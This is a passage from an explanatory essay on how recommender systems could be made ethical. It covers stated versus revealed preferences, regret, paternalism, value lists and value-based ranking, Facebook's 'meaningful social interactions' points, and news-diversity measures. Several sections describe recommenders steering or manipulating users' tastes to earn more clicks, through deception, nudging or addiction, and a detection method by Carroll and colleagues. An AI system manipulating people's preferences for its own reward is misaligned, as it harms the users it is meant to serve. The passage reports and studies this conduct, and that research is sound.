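The drawback was that the feed became less partisan mainly by showing readers fewer tweets from their political opponents, which is in effect what they had asked for. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other side. Readers' feelings about the two sides were not significantly better than under the engagement feed.

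That result also complicates the idea that bias comes from acting on impulse. Agan and colleagues had found that on Facebook, ranking by stated preferences showed people less from their own racial or religious group than ranking by engagement did. Milli and colleagues found the opposite for political groups, and suggest that political loyalty may be partly deliberate.

When several tweets tied on users' stated preferences, the researchers chose those without hostility towards political opponents. This small adjustment greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. But it relies on the designers' view that hostility is bad, so the ranking no longer follows stated preferences alone.

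Nobody used the re-ranked feed. The researchers built it afterwards from a tiny pool of tweets, about half of them chosen by the engagement ranking, and a platform would have had far more tweets that disagreed politely to choose from. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The experiment gives good evidence about which tweets people say they want, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if a platform showed them those tweets for a year.

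### Quality, coins and replies

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) studied Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight posts and respond naturally. They then saw eight different posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to what they would want in an ideal feed. Participants gave significantly more coins to reliable sources than to unreliable ones, but had not engaged more with reliable sources while scrolling.

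Kim and colleagues counted a participant as having a gap if they engaged with low-quality news but gave that kind of post one coin or none. Of the 38 people measured, 34 met this test, but it is easy to meet. Someone who spread ten coins as evenly as possible over eight posts would give six of them only one coin each, which is weak evidence that they wanted to avoid those posts. The researchers left out the four people without a gap because they wanted to interview people about the experience, not estimate how common it was.

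Twenty participants then arranged a feed for an imagined activist, free thinker or young conservative. They put trustworthy sources near the top, and their feeds were about as politically mixed as one ranked by engagement. This looks more hopeful than the Twitter result, but the researchers had deliberately supplied a balanced set of posts, and people may well choose more varied posts for an imaginary stranger than for themselves.

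Some kinds of behaviour may be much better evidence of people's values than others. In the study of 715 X users mentioned earlier, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used a correlation to measure how well posts matched people's stated values, from −1 for complete opposition to 1 for complete agreement. The accounts people followed matched their values moderately well (0.30), but the values the algorithm amplified were slightly opposed to them (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats than for Republicans.

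The posts that people liked and reposted fitted their values reasonably well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. Replies had almost no correlation with values (0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats). Because X's formula gives replies much more weight than likes, Epstein and colleagues suspect a feedback loop in which people argue with posts they dislike and the algorithm then shows them more posts like those. They haven't tested this causally, and their data on personal engagement came from only 149 people. If they are right, X could bring its feed closer to its users' values by giving replies less weight, without surveying anyone.

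*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) treats questionnaire answers as more accurate than behaviour but far scarcer. The Netflix engineer likewise said that only a small fraction of users rate anything. A platform must therefore train a model on the few people who answer and use it to guess what everyone else would have said. Shah's worry about unrepresentative answers matters in practice because people who fill in surveys may not want the same things as people who close them.

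### Unregretted time

Elon Musk has proposed a simple version of the same goal. In December 2022, soon after he bought Twitter, he said people had told him they regretted two hours spent on TikTok. According to Gizmodo, he wanted Twitter to optimise for "unregretted true human user minutes". Social Media Today reported that in January 2025 he complained that too much negativity on X "technically grows user time, but not unregretted user time", and promised to change the algorithm.

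The goal would be a better one than session length. In the table of invented feeds above, the moreish feed produces five unregretted items and the more interesting one produces eight, so a company that counted unregretted items would pick the right feed. But the measure doesn't account for how much each minute is worth. Two minutes learning how to help a choking child would count for less than an hour of mildly amusing videos. It also leaves out the effects on other people, since a person may spend an hour abusing strangers and regret none of it.

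X would also need to measure regret. PPC Land lists 15 actions that a published version of X's ranking code predicts, and none of them is regret. The closest is "not interested", which people tap when they dislike a post, usually long before they look back on how they spent the evening. Musk has announced unregretted time as an aim, but the public evidence doesn't show that the ranking formula calculates it. X may measure regret outside the published code.

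### When the user wants something harmful

Suppose a 19-year-old with an eating disorder keeps clicking on dieting videos and says in a survey that she wants more. A recommender that follows either her behaviour or her answers will recommend them. One designed to follow what she would endorse on reflection might withhold them, but the company would then be acting paternalistically by overruling her for her own good.

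The model of two selves, in which regret comes from impulse, is little help with eating disorders, because they can affect a person's considered judgement as well. Someone with an eating disorder may have thought about her weight for years and sincerely want to be thinner. A company that claims she would think differently if she were well is relying on a view of what is good for her. That view may be correct, but the company can no longer say that it is only following her wishes.

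John Stuart Mill discussed a similar problem in *On Liberty* in 1859. He allowed a bystander to pull back a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, because the man does not want to fall into the river. Philosophers now call this soft paternalism, since it protects people from choices they are not making freely or with full information. Severe illness might also justify it. Soft paternalism is difficult for a platform to apply because it has a list of videos to go on and cannot talk to the user the way a doctor can talk to a patient.

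Suppose 10,000 people watch many dieting videos and 200 of them have an eating disorder. A classifier detects 90% of those 200 and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It will flag 180 people who are ill and 490 who aren't, so nearly three-quarters of the people whose choices it overrides will be athletes, people with diabetes and others with ordinary reasons to watch. The company could reasonably accept this, because a healthy person loses little by seeing fewer dieting videos, while a steady supply of them might badly hurt someone who is ill.

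The company has a stronger case for acting if it only stops recommending the videos, because she can still search for them. It would need a much better justification to block her searches or report her to somebody.

She might also decide in advance by asking, on a good day, for six months without dieting videos. A recommender that then ignores her clicks on a bad day is following her own instruction. Vendrov and Nixon's monthly summary works on the same principle. But this approach doesn't help people who never ask, and some of the people at greatest risk may not think they have a problem.

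Most conflicts between behaviour and reflection are far less serious. A tired man who once said he wanted to watch more documentaries may still prefer a silly quiz show tonight without being ill or confused. Shah warned that if people are asked for their considered judgement, they might remove all the "unvirtuous fun" from their feeds and then stop using them. Designers can justify withholding a recommendation because it carries a serious risk of harm, but not because they have a low opinion of quiz shows.

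### Recommenders help to form preferences

People come to like things partly by being exposed to them, but this section has so far treated the user's preferences as if they existed before the recommender did. If an app plays jazz to someone for a year and they end up loving jazz, the company can truthfully claim to give them what they want, even though the app may have helped create that preference.

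In *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* (2018), Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman describe a recommender as software whose reward depends on what the user does. Such software gets more reward by steering the user, whether or not the user benefits. They distinguish several ways of steering, including deception, coercion, trading and nudging. A misleading thumbnail, for example, is deception, a next video that starts by itself is a nudge, and a useful suggestion is closer to a trade, since both sides gain. They also warn of slower effects, such as behavioural addiction and changes in what people believe.

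The anthropologist Nick Seaver spent time with people who build recommenders, and in *Captivating Algorithms* (2019) he describes how readily they spoke of "hooking" users. They had once judged a system by how accurately it predicted people's ratings, but came to judge it by how well it kept people coming back. Seaver compares recommenders to animal traps. A good trap relies on the animal's own habits, so the animal walks in by itself. He thinks this comparison describes recommenders better than an argument over whether users are free or coerced, because a trapped animal has in a sense done what it wanted.

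A recommender that maximizes clicks over time can have an incentive to change people's tastes. Imagine a gardener who clicks on 30% of gardening posts and 10% of political ones. After seeing 20 political posts, she would become absorbed in politics and click on 50% of the political posts that followed. A recommender that maximizes only the chance of the next click will always show her gardening posts and get about 30 clicks from 100 posts. One that maximizes total clicks across all 100 will show her only political posts, because the first 20 should get about 2 clicks and the other 80 about 40, which is 12 more than gardening posts would get.

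In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues proposed a way to detect this before a recommender is released. They first train a model on past records to predict how people's preferences respond to what they see. They then use it to estimate how a new recommender would change those preferences, and compare those changes with a set of "safe shifts", which could be the changes that would happen without the system's interference. Finally, they train the recommender to stay close to the safe shifts. This worked in experiments with simulated users, and the recommender still earned engagement. The researchers could check their estimates because they knew the simulated users' true preferences, which nobody can do with the gardener.

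Evidence from real people is mixed. Milli and colleagues cite experiments by Guess and colleagues on Facebook and Instagram, which found that changing the ranking for up to three months had no significant effect on affective polarization (dislike of political opponents as people). *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, by Gauthier and colleagues, reports a 2023 experiment in which people who switched from a chronological to an algorithmic feed moved towards more conservative opinions on some issues over seven weeks. Their party loyalties and affective polarization did not change significantly. People who switched the other way showed no comparable effect. One likely reason is that the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off.

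That experiment shows that a feed can change what real people think and whom they follow. So far, only simulations have shown a recommender changing people's tastes to make them easier to please. But because a feed can influence whom people follow, the accounts they follow are a less reliable guide to their own choices. Milli and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their study, where Twitter's algorithm had probably suggested some of the accounts in the chronological feed.

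People often want their tastes to change, so it would make no sense for a recommender to prevent every change. Ashton and Franklin argue in *Solutions to Preference Manipulation in Recommender Systems Require Knowledge of Meta-Preferences*, also from 2022, that designers need to know people's preferences about their own preferences. Someone may want to learn to enjoy opera, or to stop enjoying celebrity gossip. A recommender that helped them would be changing their preferences with their approval, but one that got the gardener hooked on politics might be doing so without the gardener's approval.

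This argument concerns what designers should find out, but Ashton and Franklin don't offer a tested way to do it. The gardener's answer may also depend on when she is asked. Before the change she might say that she never wants to become obsessed with politics, and afterwards she might be grateful for the change. If the company asks only afterwards, it can count almost anyone it successfully manipulates as a satisfied customer. Asking beforehand is a better safeguard, although it would also rule out some changes that she would have been glad of.

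## Can the values be written down and built into the ranking?

A recommender that follows its user's wishes, even those she has thought through, will promote accuracy or fairness only if she wants them. Some researchers therefore define an ethical recommender as one that promotes a stated set of values, including values that protect other people. Designers who accept this definition have to write the values down, find a way to measure each one and add the measurements to the ranking score.

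### A list of values

In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray and colleagues compiled a list of values that later projects have used. They define values as "what a person or group of people consider important in life", a phrase from earlier work on value-sensitive design.

They drafted a list of values from four sources: a survey of AI ethics policies, a large study of BBC users, a set of well-being measures and a procedure for ethical design from the IEEE, an engineers' association. They then consulted about 40 people through the Partnership on AI, a non-profit body of roughly 100 companies, universities, media organisations and civil society groups. In a survey, participants picked a type of recommender, such as a news aggregator, and rated how much each value on the list mattered for it. At a workshop, they discussed the values in small groups. The authors added values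 from the discussions and from participants' suggested reading, then merged and edited the entries over several rounds.

Almost all the workshop participants were based in the United States. The authors expected this and tried to offset it by drawing on the feminist ethic of care and on African philosophies that emphasise bonds among people.

The 2022 version grouped the values under five themes:

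| Theme | Some of the values |
|---|---|
| Usefulness | Control over the recommender, agency in the rest of life |
| Well-being | Mental health, connection, self-expression, entertainment |
| Legal and human rights | Privacy, freedom of expression, fairness, transparency |
| Public discourse | Accuracy, diversity, tolerance |
| Safety | Protection from bullying, attacks and disturbing content |

The 2024 journal version lists 32 values and adds a sixth theme, societal values, which includes labour, tradition and environmental sustainability. It reports that these did not come up as particularly relevant to online platforms, though they may matter more in some cultures. Almost all the workshop's participants came from one country, so it is weak evidence that these values don't matter elsewhere.

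Asked why they wrote about values when harms such as depression seem more urgent, Stray and colleagues replied that medical ethics requires doctors to do good as well as avoid harm. An empty feed would avoid harm but do no good. But it will be much harder for people to agree on what a feed should inspire them to do than to agree that it should not make anyone depressed.

The values also conflict. Free expression conflicts with safety because some users will feel threatened if a platform lets people say anything. A platform could infer that someone has a disease and show them useful information early, but only by violating their privacy. Entertaining posts may satisfy a person tonight, while informative ones do more good over a year, including for other people.

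Many values on the list also serve other values on it. Control, privacy and transparency matter largely because they serve deeper principles such as autonomy, so a company that gave every value its own weight could count the same good several times. Stray and colleagues do not claim that their list is complete or universal, and they do not rank the values. A designer can use the list to identify what to consider, but not to decide which of two posts should come first.

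### From a value to a classifier

Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, had already described how companies build a value into a ranking. They called the practice "values engineering" and divided it into identification, operationalisation and adjustment.

Clickbait is their simplest case. A company notices that people click on misleading headlines and leave almost at once, so its staff name the problem and define it. To detect it, Yahoo and Facebook first tried simple measures, such as how long people stayed on a page, but classifiers trained on examples that people had labelled worked better. The company can then use the classifier to demote individual items, make "less clickbait" one of the goals on which it trains the recommender, or favour changes that reduce clickbait when it decides what to launch.

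The same method can promote things a company wants more of. Twitter built a prototype that measured "healthy conversation" with models trained on human labels. Spotify defined a fair playlist as one with songs by artists at different levels of popularity, so it needed no classifier.

This approach has worked for several problems, but the authors criticise it for being reactive. Each problem takes months or years to fix, and the fix can cause new problems. For example, a company that switches from rewarding clicks to rewarding time spent may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. Staff also tend to notice the problems that affect them and their friends, and they define those problems according to their own moral views. The people who label the examples have their own views too, and models that detect toxic language, for instance, can misread what people say in ways that are biased by race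 and gender.

### Meaningful social interactions

The 2021 paper described Facebook's switch to "meaningful social interactions" as an attempt to rank by well-being, and noted that nobody had published the results. Later that year, Hagey and Horwitz's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (2021) reported many of those results from internal documents.

Mark Zuckerberg publicly justified the change by citing research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people than interacting with friends and family. According to the documents, another reason was that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and the company feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. Rachel Metz of CNN Business, who also saw internal documents, reported that Facebook came up with the plan in December 2017 and launched it early in 2018.

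To rank by meaningful interaction, Facebook had to turn it into a number. In its internal point system, a like was worth 1 point. An emoji reaction, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation was worth 5. A significant comment, a message or any other reshare was worth 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points depending on whether the people interacting were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

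Suppose a photo of a new baby gets 100 likes, 10 heart reactions and 5 significant comments, while a post insulting a political party gets 10 likes, 10 angry reactions and 40 significant comments. The point values are the same for congratulations and abuse, so before the multipliers, the photo earns 100 + 50 + 150 = 300 points and the insult earns 10 + 50 + 1,200 = 1,260.

The change succeeded by the company's main measures. People spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments fell more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. One memo reported that people found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But in surveys in the summer of 2018, many users said their feeds had become worse. Facebook's data scientists concluded that the heavy weight on reshares was making angry voices louder.

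Publishers and politicians had noticed as well. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained that a list of things white people say had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them arguing about race, while articles on self-care and animals struggled to spread. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had led it to make 80% of its posts negative, up from half.

These complaints came from people with something to gain. BuzzFeed was losing traffic, and a party that runs a nasty campaign has a reason to blame the algorithm. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but the count covers the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence, which would have made people angrier however posts were ranked.

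Facebook's own tests are better evidence. The formula boosted posts that people were likely to comment on or share further down a chain of reshares. When Facebook reduced this boost for civic and health information, less false content spread, so it made the change for those topics in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on such problems, then proposed extending the change. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea but said "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact" (MSI stands for meaningful social interactions). Facebook had introduced MSI points to measure whether the feed was good for people, and was now using them to decide whether to make the feed less harmful.

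In a statement to Fox Business (*Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*), Facebook replied that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before it existed, and that research showed meaningful engagement with friends and family was better for people's well-being than the alternative. This is a fair answer to anyone who blames Facebook for all the world's divisions, but it does not address the memos' narrower claim that the formula rewarded outrage. Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president, came closer to addressing that claim when he told Hagey and Horwitz that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that the company had a team to limit the damage. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

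### Ranking by 19 values

Facebook tried to infer a value from how people responded to a post. A language model can instead read the post and estimate which values it expresses. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues built a ranking on this idea in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2026).

They took their values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory describes 19 basic values that people in many cultures recognise. Schwartz arranges them in a circle, where neighbouring values, such as caring and equality, have similar motives, and values on opposite sides, such as caring and achievement, tend to conflict.

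The method has three steps. First, GPT-4o reads each post, including its images and links, and labels it from 0 to 6 for each value. Next, the user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, where a negative weight means "show me less of this". The system then multiplies each label by its weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ wᵥ × labelᵥ

In this invented example, a user wants to see a lot of caring, some achievement and as little wealth as possible. Her other weights are 0.

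| Post | Caring (weight 1) | Achievement (weight 0.5) | Wealth (weight −1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal for a sick neighbour | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Colleague's promotion | 0 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Collection of luxury watches | 0 | 2 | 6 | −5 |

The formula has the same form as the engagement score, but the user can see what each weight means and change it. However, the scale gives a 0 both to posts that contradict a value and to posts that have nothing to do with it. A post jeering at the sick neighbour would get the same 0 for caring as a weather forecast, so this user's caring slider could not push it below the forecast.

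In the first experiment, 141 American X users answered a 57-item questionnaire about their values. For each of a person's four highest values, the researchers ranked about 270 posts from that person's feed by that value alone. The participant then saw the top 20 posts beside the top 20 from X's ranking, without labels, and had to say which feed contained more of the value. Participants were right 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 89.7% for caring, but only 47.1% for "interpersonal conformity", which means avoiding upsetting or harming others, and that was no better than chance.

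In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves. Everyone saw 19 sliders but could move only one to five of them, or all 19, depending on their group. People who changed exactly one slider later picked out their own feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who changed more than one. Recognition did not fall significantly further as people changed more sliders. The comparison between one slider and several was also exploratory, and the planned test for a steady decline found no significant effect.

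Jahanbakhsh and colleagues then compared the order of the posts in the two feeds for the 47 people who could use every slider. The average Kendall's tau was 0.06, on a scale where 1 means identical orders, 0 unrelated ones and −1 reversed ones. The researchers conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see, but the average alone isn't enough to show this, because a random shuffle would also average about 0. Better evidence that the new order meant something is that people's slider settings correlated moderately with their questionnaire answers, at 0.39 on average.

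The re-ranked feeds contained more about the welfare of others, whereas X's ranking had favoured pleasure and novelty. However, each participant used the system for only one session, and people may recognise a feed without wanting to read it every day. The sliders also only rearranged posts that X's algorithm had already selected, so someone who asked for more posts about achievement would get none if X had selected none.

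### A library of 78 values

Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Alexandria*, let X users choose from a much longer list of values. They collected 145 values from six sources, including Stray and colleagues' list, three classic lists from psychology, and studies of users on Reddit and the Chinese platform Weibo. They then dropped every value that a model could not identify in a single post, which left 111, and merged those that usually appeared in the same posts, which left 78.

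The values they dropped included "control over your recommender", which describes a platform, and "diversity of content", which describes a whole feed. Systems that work by labelling posts cannot capture such values, which is a serious limit. Diversity is central to many proposals for recommenders that serve democracy, and privacy and accountability depend on how a company behaves.

*Alexandria* is a browser extension, so it works without X's help. It collects about 70 posts from the user's feed, and GPT-4o mini labels each one 0, 1 or 2 for every value the user has chosen. The extension multiplies the labels by the user's weights and shows the new order within about ten seconds.

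Of 12 people who tried both the full library and one of the six original lists, 10 preferred the library. In a larger experiment with 257 people, those who had the library used nearly half of its values on average, and 31.8% of them used even the least popular value, "committing". The set of values people were given also changed how much weight they gave to each one. People with only a single list gave "equality" an average weight of 0.50, while people with the library gave it 0.07. Kolluri and colleagues suspect that the second group used more specific values instead, such as "tolerance" and "broadminded". If so, a company would be wrong to assume that someone who gives "equality" a low weight cares little about it.

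Jahanbakhsh and colleagues object that *Alexandria* doesn't represent which values conflict. Schwartz's circle does, but their own sliders still let a user turn up two opposing values at once. Their experiment raises a harder problem for *Alexandria*, because participants were worse at recognising their own feed once they had changed more than one value, and *Alexandria* offers dozens. People liked having that many to choose from, but Kolluri and colleagues recorded only which values they chose, not whether they could recognise the resulting feed.

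### Can a model recognise a value?

A user's weights are useful only if the labels they multiply are accurate. Kolluri and colleagues checked 12 of their values and found that the model agreed with people about whether a value was present 81.2% of the time. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with the average rating from several people. The model was off by 0.95 points on average, slightly less than the 1.07 points by which a typical person differed from the others.

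In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) collected the ratings used in that comparison from 1,079 people, who labelled 5,211 posts. Their results are less encouraging. People often disagreed about which values a post expressed, and agreement between them and an off-the-shelf model was even lower. For example, everyone thought that a post saying not all disabilities are visible expressed equality, but they were divided over whether it expressed humility.

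Both results can be true because a model can be close to the average rating but far from most people's ratings. If five people rate a post's humility as 0, 0, 3, 6 and 6, a model that predicts 3 matches the average exactly but is wrong by 3 points for four of the five, one of whom may be the person whose feed it is ranking.

Epstein and colleagues trained a model that adjusts its labels to each user after the user rates a few posts. People agreed with its labels more than with other people's. This should help people setting up their own feeds, but it is less useful to a company that wants one public standard, because two people with identical settings would get different rankings of the same posts.

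In *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could recognise what a particular community values. They collected 75,000 comments from 15 Reddit communities and asked models to separate those in the top 5% by votes from those in the bottom 70%. They scored each model by the chance that it would rank a random comment from the top group above a random one from the bottom group, so guessing would score 0.5.

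General language models given only instructions and context scored 0.62 at best. Smaller models trained separately on each community averaged 0.74. With simple instructions, the general models missed over 80% of the comments that communities had voted to the top. They tended to reject short jokes, swearing and references that only members would understand, and to prefer comments that sounded thorough. Giving GPT-4o Schwartz's values as a guide raised its score only from 0.58 to 0.60.

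The test is limited by the age of its comments, which date from 2016 and 2017, and by its general models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini, which are well behind today's best. Votes also depend on when someone posts and how many people see the comment. Because votes are a form of engagement, a model that failed to predict them may have identified a comment's values correctly and misjudged only its popularity. The errors still matter for ranking, because a feed that relied on a general model's quality ratings could rank jokes too low in a gaming forum whose members bond over them.

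### Different groups, different rankings

Even with perfect labels, someone would have to choose the weights. For *Practitioners Versus Users*, Chen, Piao and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 users and 10 practitioners of recommenders on Chinese platforms that sell local services such as restaurant meals. The interviews covered recommendation quality, privacy, transparency, fairness and trustworthiness. The two groups approached fairness from different starting points, and users thought practitioners were doing too little about privacy and trustworthiness. A company could therefore win everyone's approval for saying it values fairness and still build something its users consider unfair.

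KInIT, a Slovak research institute, found similar differences when it asked people with a stake in an industrial partner's recommender to rate 31 values from one to five. The list was based on Stray and colleagues'. The researchers compiled a top ten for each group and then wrote workshop scenarios in which several values conflicted, according to *D2.1 Validated self assessment and checklist for Trustworthy RS* (2026). According to *Project HERMES*, also from KInIT, business participants emphasised the organisation's goals and efficiency, while outsiders emphasised users' well-being and effects on society. Developers favoured values they could turn into technical requirements, such as accuracy and transparency.

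The developers' preference is understandable, but they write the code. If they start with the values that are easiest to measure, they may never add the others to the ranking score, even if every group agreed that those values mattered.

Voting is one way to settle such differences. Stray and colleagues' 2021 paper describes a volunteer food delivery service whose drivers, donors, recipients and staff helped design the system for matching donations with recipients. Each participant helped build a model of their preferences. The system then combined the models' rankings using a Borda count, a voting method in which an option earns more points the higher it is ranked. The researchers reported that the new system distributed food better and that people considered it fairer. This approach would be much harder for Facebook, which had nearly three billion users in 2021.

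## What would an ethical recommender owe to democracy?

Researchers who study news define an ethical recommender as one that helps people play their part as citizens. They judge it by the whole selection of articles it offers, and they care a great deal about variety across that selection, which *Alexandria* could not measure.

Engineers usually measure variety by how much the articles in a list differ from one another. A list with a cake recipe, a football result and a horoscope would score well on this measure without telling readers how the country is run. News researchers prefer *normative diversity*, or variety judged against a view of what the media should do for society. People disagree about what the media should do, so designers have to choose a theory of democracy before they can rank articles by this definition.

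### Four models of democracy, four front pages

Helberger (2019) says in *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders* that the media's two main jobs are to inform citizens and to provide a forum where they can encounter one another's opinions. A recommender can inform each reader well and still weaken the forum, because readers no longer see the same news. How much this matters depends on the role citizens should play in a democracy. Helberger examines this for the liberal, participatory and deliberative models of democracy, and more briefly for a critical one.

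Suppose a government proposes to cut disability benefits, and one of a newspaper's readers mostly reads about football.

Under the liberal model, people decide for themselves what they need to know, and their main political task is to vote. The football fan's front page would be mostly football, as long as she could easily find news of any crisis and, before an election, the parties' promises. She could also choose how the paper ranked her articles and limit the data it collected about her. Helberger sees a use even for narrow feeds, since someone who reads only about pensions may become an expert other citizens can rely on.

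Under the participatory model, citizens share in governing and need to follow politics. Every reader would see the benefits plan near the top, though the football fan might get a short explanation and a campaigner a long analysis. The main political views would appear roughly in proportion to their support in society, and the writing could be warm or rousing to encourage people to get involved.

The deliberative model assumes that people form their opinions by reasoning with one another. The benefits plan would again be near the top, but the cases for and against it would get equal space, in a calm tone, however many people held each view. The recommender might also pick out arguments new to this reader. This approach resembles bridging-based ranking, which favours items valued by people who usually disagree, but a deliberative front page could include an article that one side hated.

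Supporters of the critical model think calm debate favours people who already have power. A recommender built on this model would lead its front page with disabled people's own accounts of living on benefits, including angry ones. Helberger doubts that the market would produce such a recommender, but suggests that charities, civil rights groups or public broadcasters might want one.

Helberger concludes that there is "no gold standard" for a democratic recommender. Maximising clicks doesn't automatically make a feed liberal, though a company could claim that it does, and she says the first wave of recommenders corresponded to the liberal model. Clicks are often poor evidence of what people would freely choose, and she says that a liberal recommender must reflect its users' free choices. She is also suspicious of feeds that people can neither understand nor adjust.

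The deliberative model raises a different problem, because a recommender has to work out a reader's opinions before it can challenge them. That requires the kind of political profile that a liberal would consider a threat to privacy.

### Five measures

*Recommenders with a mission* (Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues, 2020), which Helberger co-wrote, turned the four models into five measures. The table shows each model's targets, with a dash where the researchers set none.

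| Measure | What it captures | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Match with the reader's past reading | Close in topic and difficulty | Close in difficulty, looser in topic | – | – |
| Fragmentation | How little the news stories shown to different readers overlap | High | Low | Low | – |
| Activation | Strength of emotion in the articles | – | Medium | Low | High |
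| Representation | Balance of opinions | – | In proportion to their prominence | Equal | Inverted, so that rarer views get more space |
| Alternative voices | Presence of people from minorities | – | Medium | – | High |

Fragmentation depends on which stories readers see, not which individual articles. If one reader sees a report on a benefits plan and another sees a column about it, both have seen the same story.

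Some of the measures are crude. To estimate activation, software rates an article's emotion from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive) and then ignores the sign, so a joyful wedding report can score the same as a furious attack on the government. Anger also makes some people act and others withdraw. The measure of alternative voices counts a mention even if it is only a complaint about the person. In a later test, the researchers treated anyone named in an article who had no Wikipedia page as a minority voice. That would include an obscure white banker and exclude Malala Yousafzai. The researchers call this method "largely oversimplified" and present all five measures as a starting point for discussion between editors and engineers.

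None of the measures checks whether an article is true. A publisher that carries other people's articles would also need something like ratings of news sources.

### Comparing a list with a target

The original five measures used different scales, and most did not account for the order of the articles. *RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2022) replaced them with a single formula that compares the mix of articles in a list with a target mix.

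Readers are less likely to see articles further down a list, so RADio gives each article a weight of 1 divided by its rank. The share of the list that belongs to category *x* is then:

Q(x) = (total weight of articles in category x) / (total weight of all articles)

The target mix, P, might come from all the articles available, from the reader's history, from another reader's recommendations or from an ideal such as equal shares. If M is the mix halfway between P and Q, then:

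distance = √( ½ Σ P(x) log₂[P(x)/M(x)] + ½ Σ Q(x) log₂[Q(x)/M(x)] )

The distance, known as the Jensen–Shannon distance, is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common.

Suppose a newspaper recommends four articles about the benefits plan. The top two support it and the other two oppose it. Their weights, from top to bottom, are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, so the supporting articles have 72% of the total weight although they make up half the list. Suppose also that 75% of all the articles the newspaper could have recommended support the plan.

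| Model | Target mix (support / oppose) | Distance from the list |
|---|---|---|
| Participatory | 75% / 25% | 0.03 |
| Deliberative | 50% / 50% | 0.19 |
| Critical | 25% / 75% | 0.41 |

The same list is nearly perfect under the participatory model and poor under the critical one. Moving the second article to the bottom would reduce the list's distance from the deliberative target to 0.09 but increase its distance from the participatory target to 0.14.

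A distance also doesn't show the direction in which a list differs from its target. Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2024), in a longer version of *RADio*, suggest that a publisher with critical aims should look for a high distance from the articles available. In the example, a list of only supporting articles would be 0.37 away from the available mix, and an evenly balanced list would be 0.22 away. A publisher that followed this advice would therefore pick the list that left out the less common view. It would do better to seek a low distance from an inverted target, as the 2020 paper proposed.

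The 2024 paper tested the formula on the records of a million users of Microsoft's MSN News, collected over six weeks in 2019. The usual measure of variety gave four modern recommenders almost identical scores, between 0.98 and 0.99. RADio showed a clearer contrast between those four and a recommender that chose articles at random:

| Distance from | Four modern recommenders | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
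| Topics the reader had read about before | 0.57 to 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Mix of political figures and parties in the available articles | 0.12 to 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Mix of minority and majority voices in the available articles | 0.04 | 0.07 |

The researchers reject the conclusion that random choice is the best critical recommender, although it scored highest on distance. Random lists probably scored high because short lists differ from the full supply by chance, some with more minority voices and some with fewer. MSN is also an awkward place to test ideas about democracy, since much of its content is sport, lifestyle and entertainment.

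### Who chooses the target?

If a newspaper never interviews tenants, its recommender can offer a representative selection of its housing articles and readers still won't hear from a tenant in any of them. Vrijenhoek and colleagues acknowledge that their formula can't detect a skew in the target, the mix of views that recommendations are compared with. They suggest taking the target from outside the newspaper, for example from competitors' coverage or the parties' shares of power. These targets also have gaps, since one based on seats in parliament leaves out supporters of parties that won none.

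They want each media organisation to choose its own model after discussion among its editors, engineers and managers. They also warn of "ethics-washing", in which a company adopts meaningless measures just to say it has them.

It is reasonable to leave the choice of values to a newspaper when its readers can easily buy another with different politics. This argument is much weaker for a platform that supplies most of the news a person sees. *Diversity in News Recommendations* (2020), a manifesto from an expert workshop, recommended that governments help several recommender systems coexist, so that no single choice of values would determine what everyone reads.

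### Steering towards the target

RADio evaluates a list that a recommender has already produced. *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift* (Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues, 2026) presents NAILS, a method that changes the list. Two of the paper's seven authors work for the Danish publisher JP/Politikens.

NAILS starts with an existing recommender's estimate of how likely a reader is to choose each article. If every article belongs to one category, it adjusts the estimate like this:

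new score = old probability × (target share of the category / current share of the category)

Suppose a recommender gives crime 30% of its recommendations and politics 10%, and the editors want 20% for each. NAILS multiplies the score of every crime article by two-thirds and doubles the score of every politics article. A crime article that scored 9% falls to 6%, and a politics article that scored 4% rises to 8% and overtakes it. The system then rescales the scores so that they add up to 100%. Each reader's order of preference within a category stays the same, and nobody has to retrain the recommender. A separate setting controls the strength of the adjustment.

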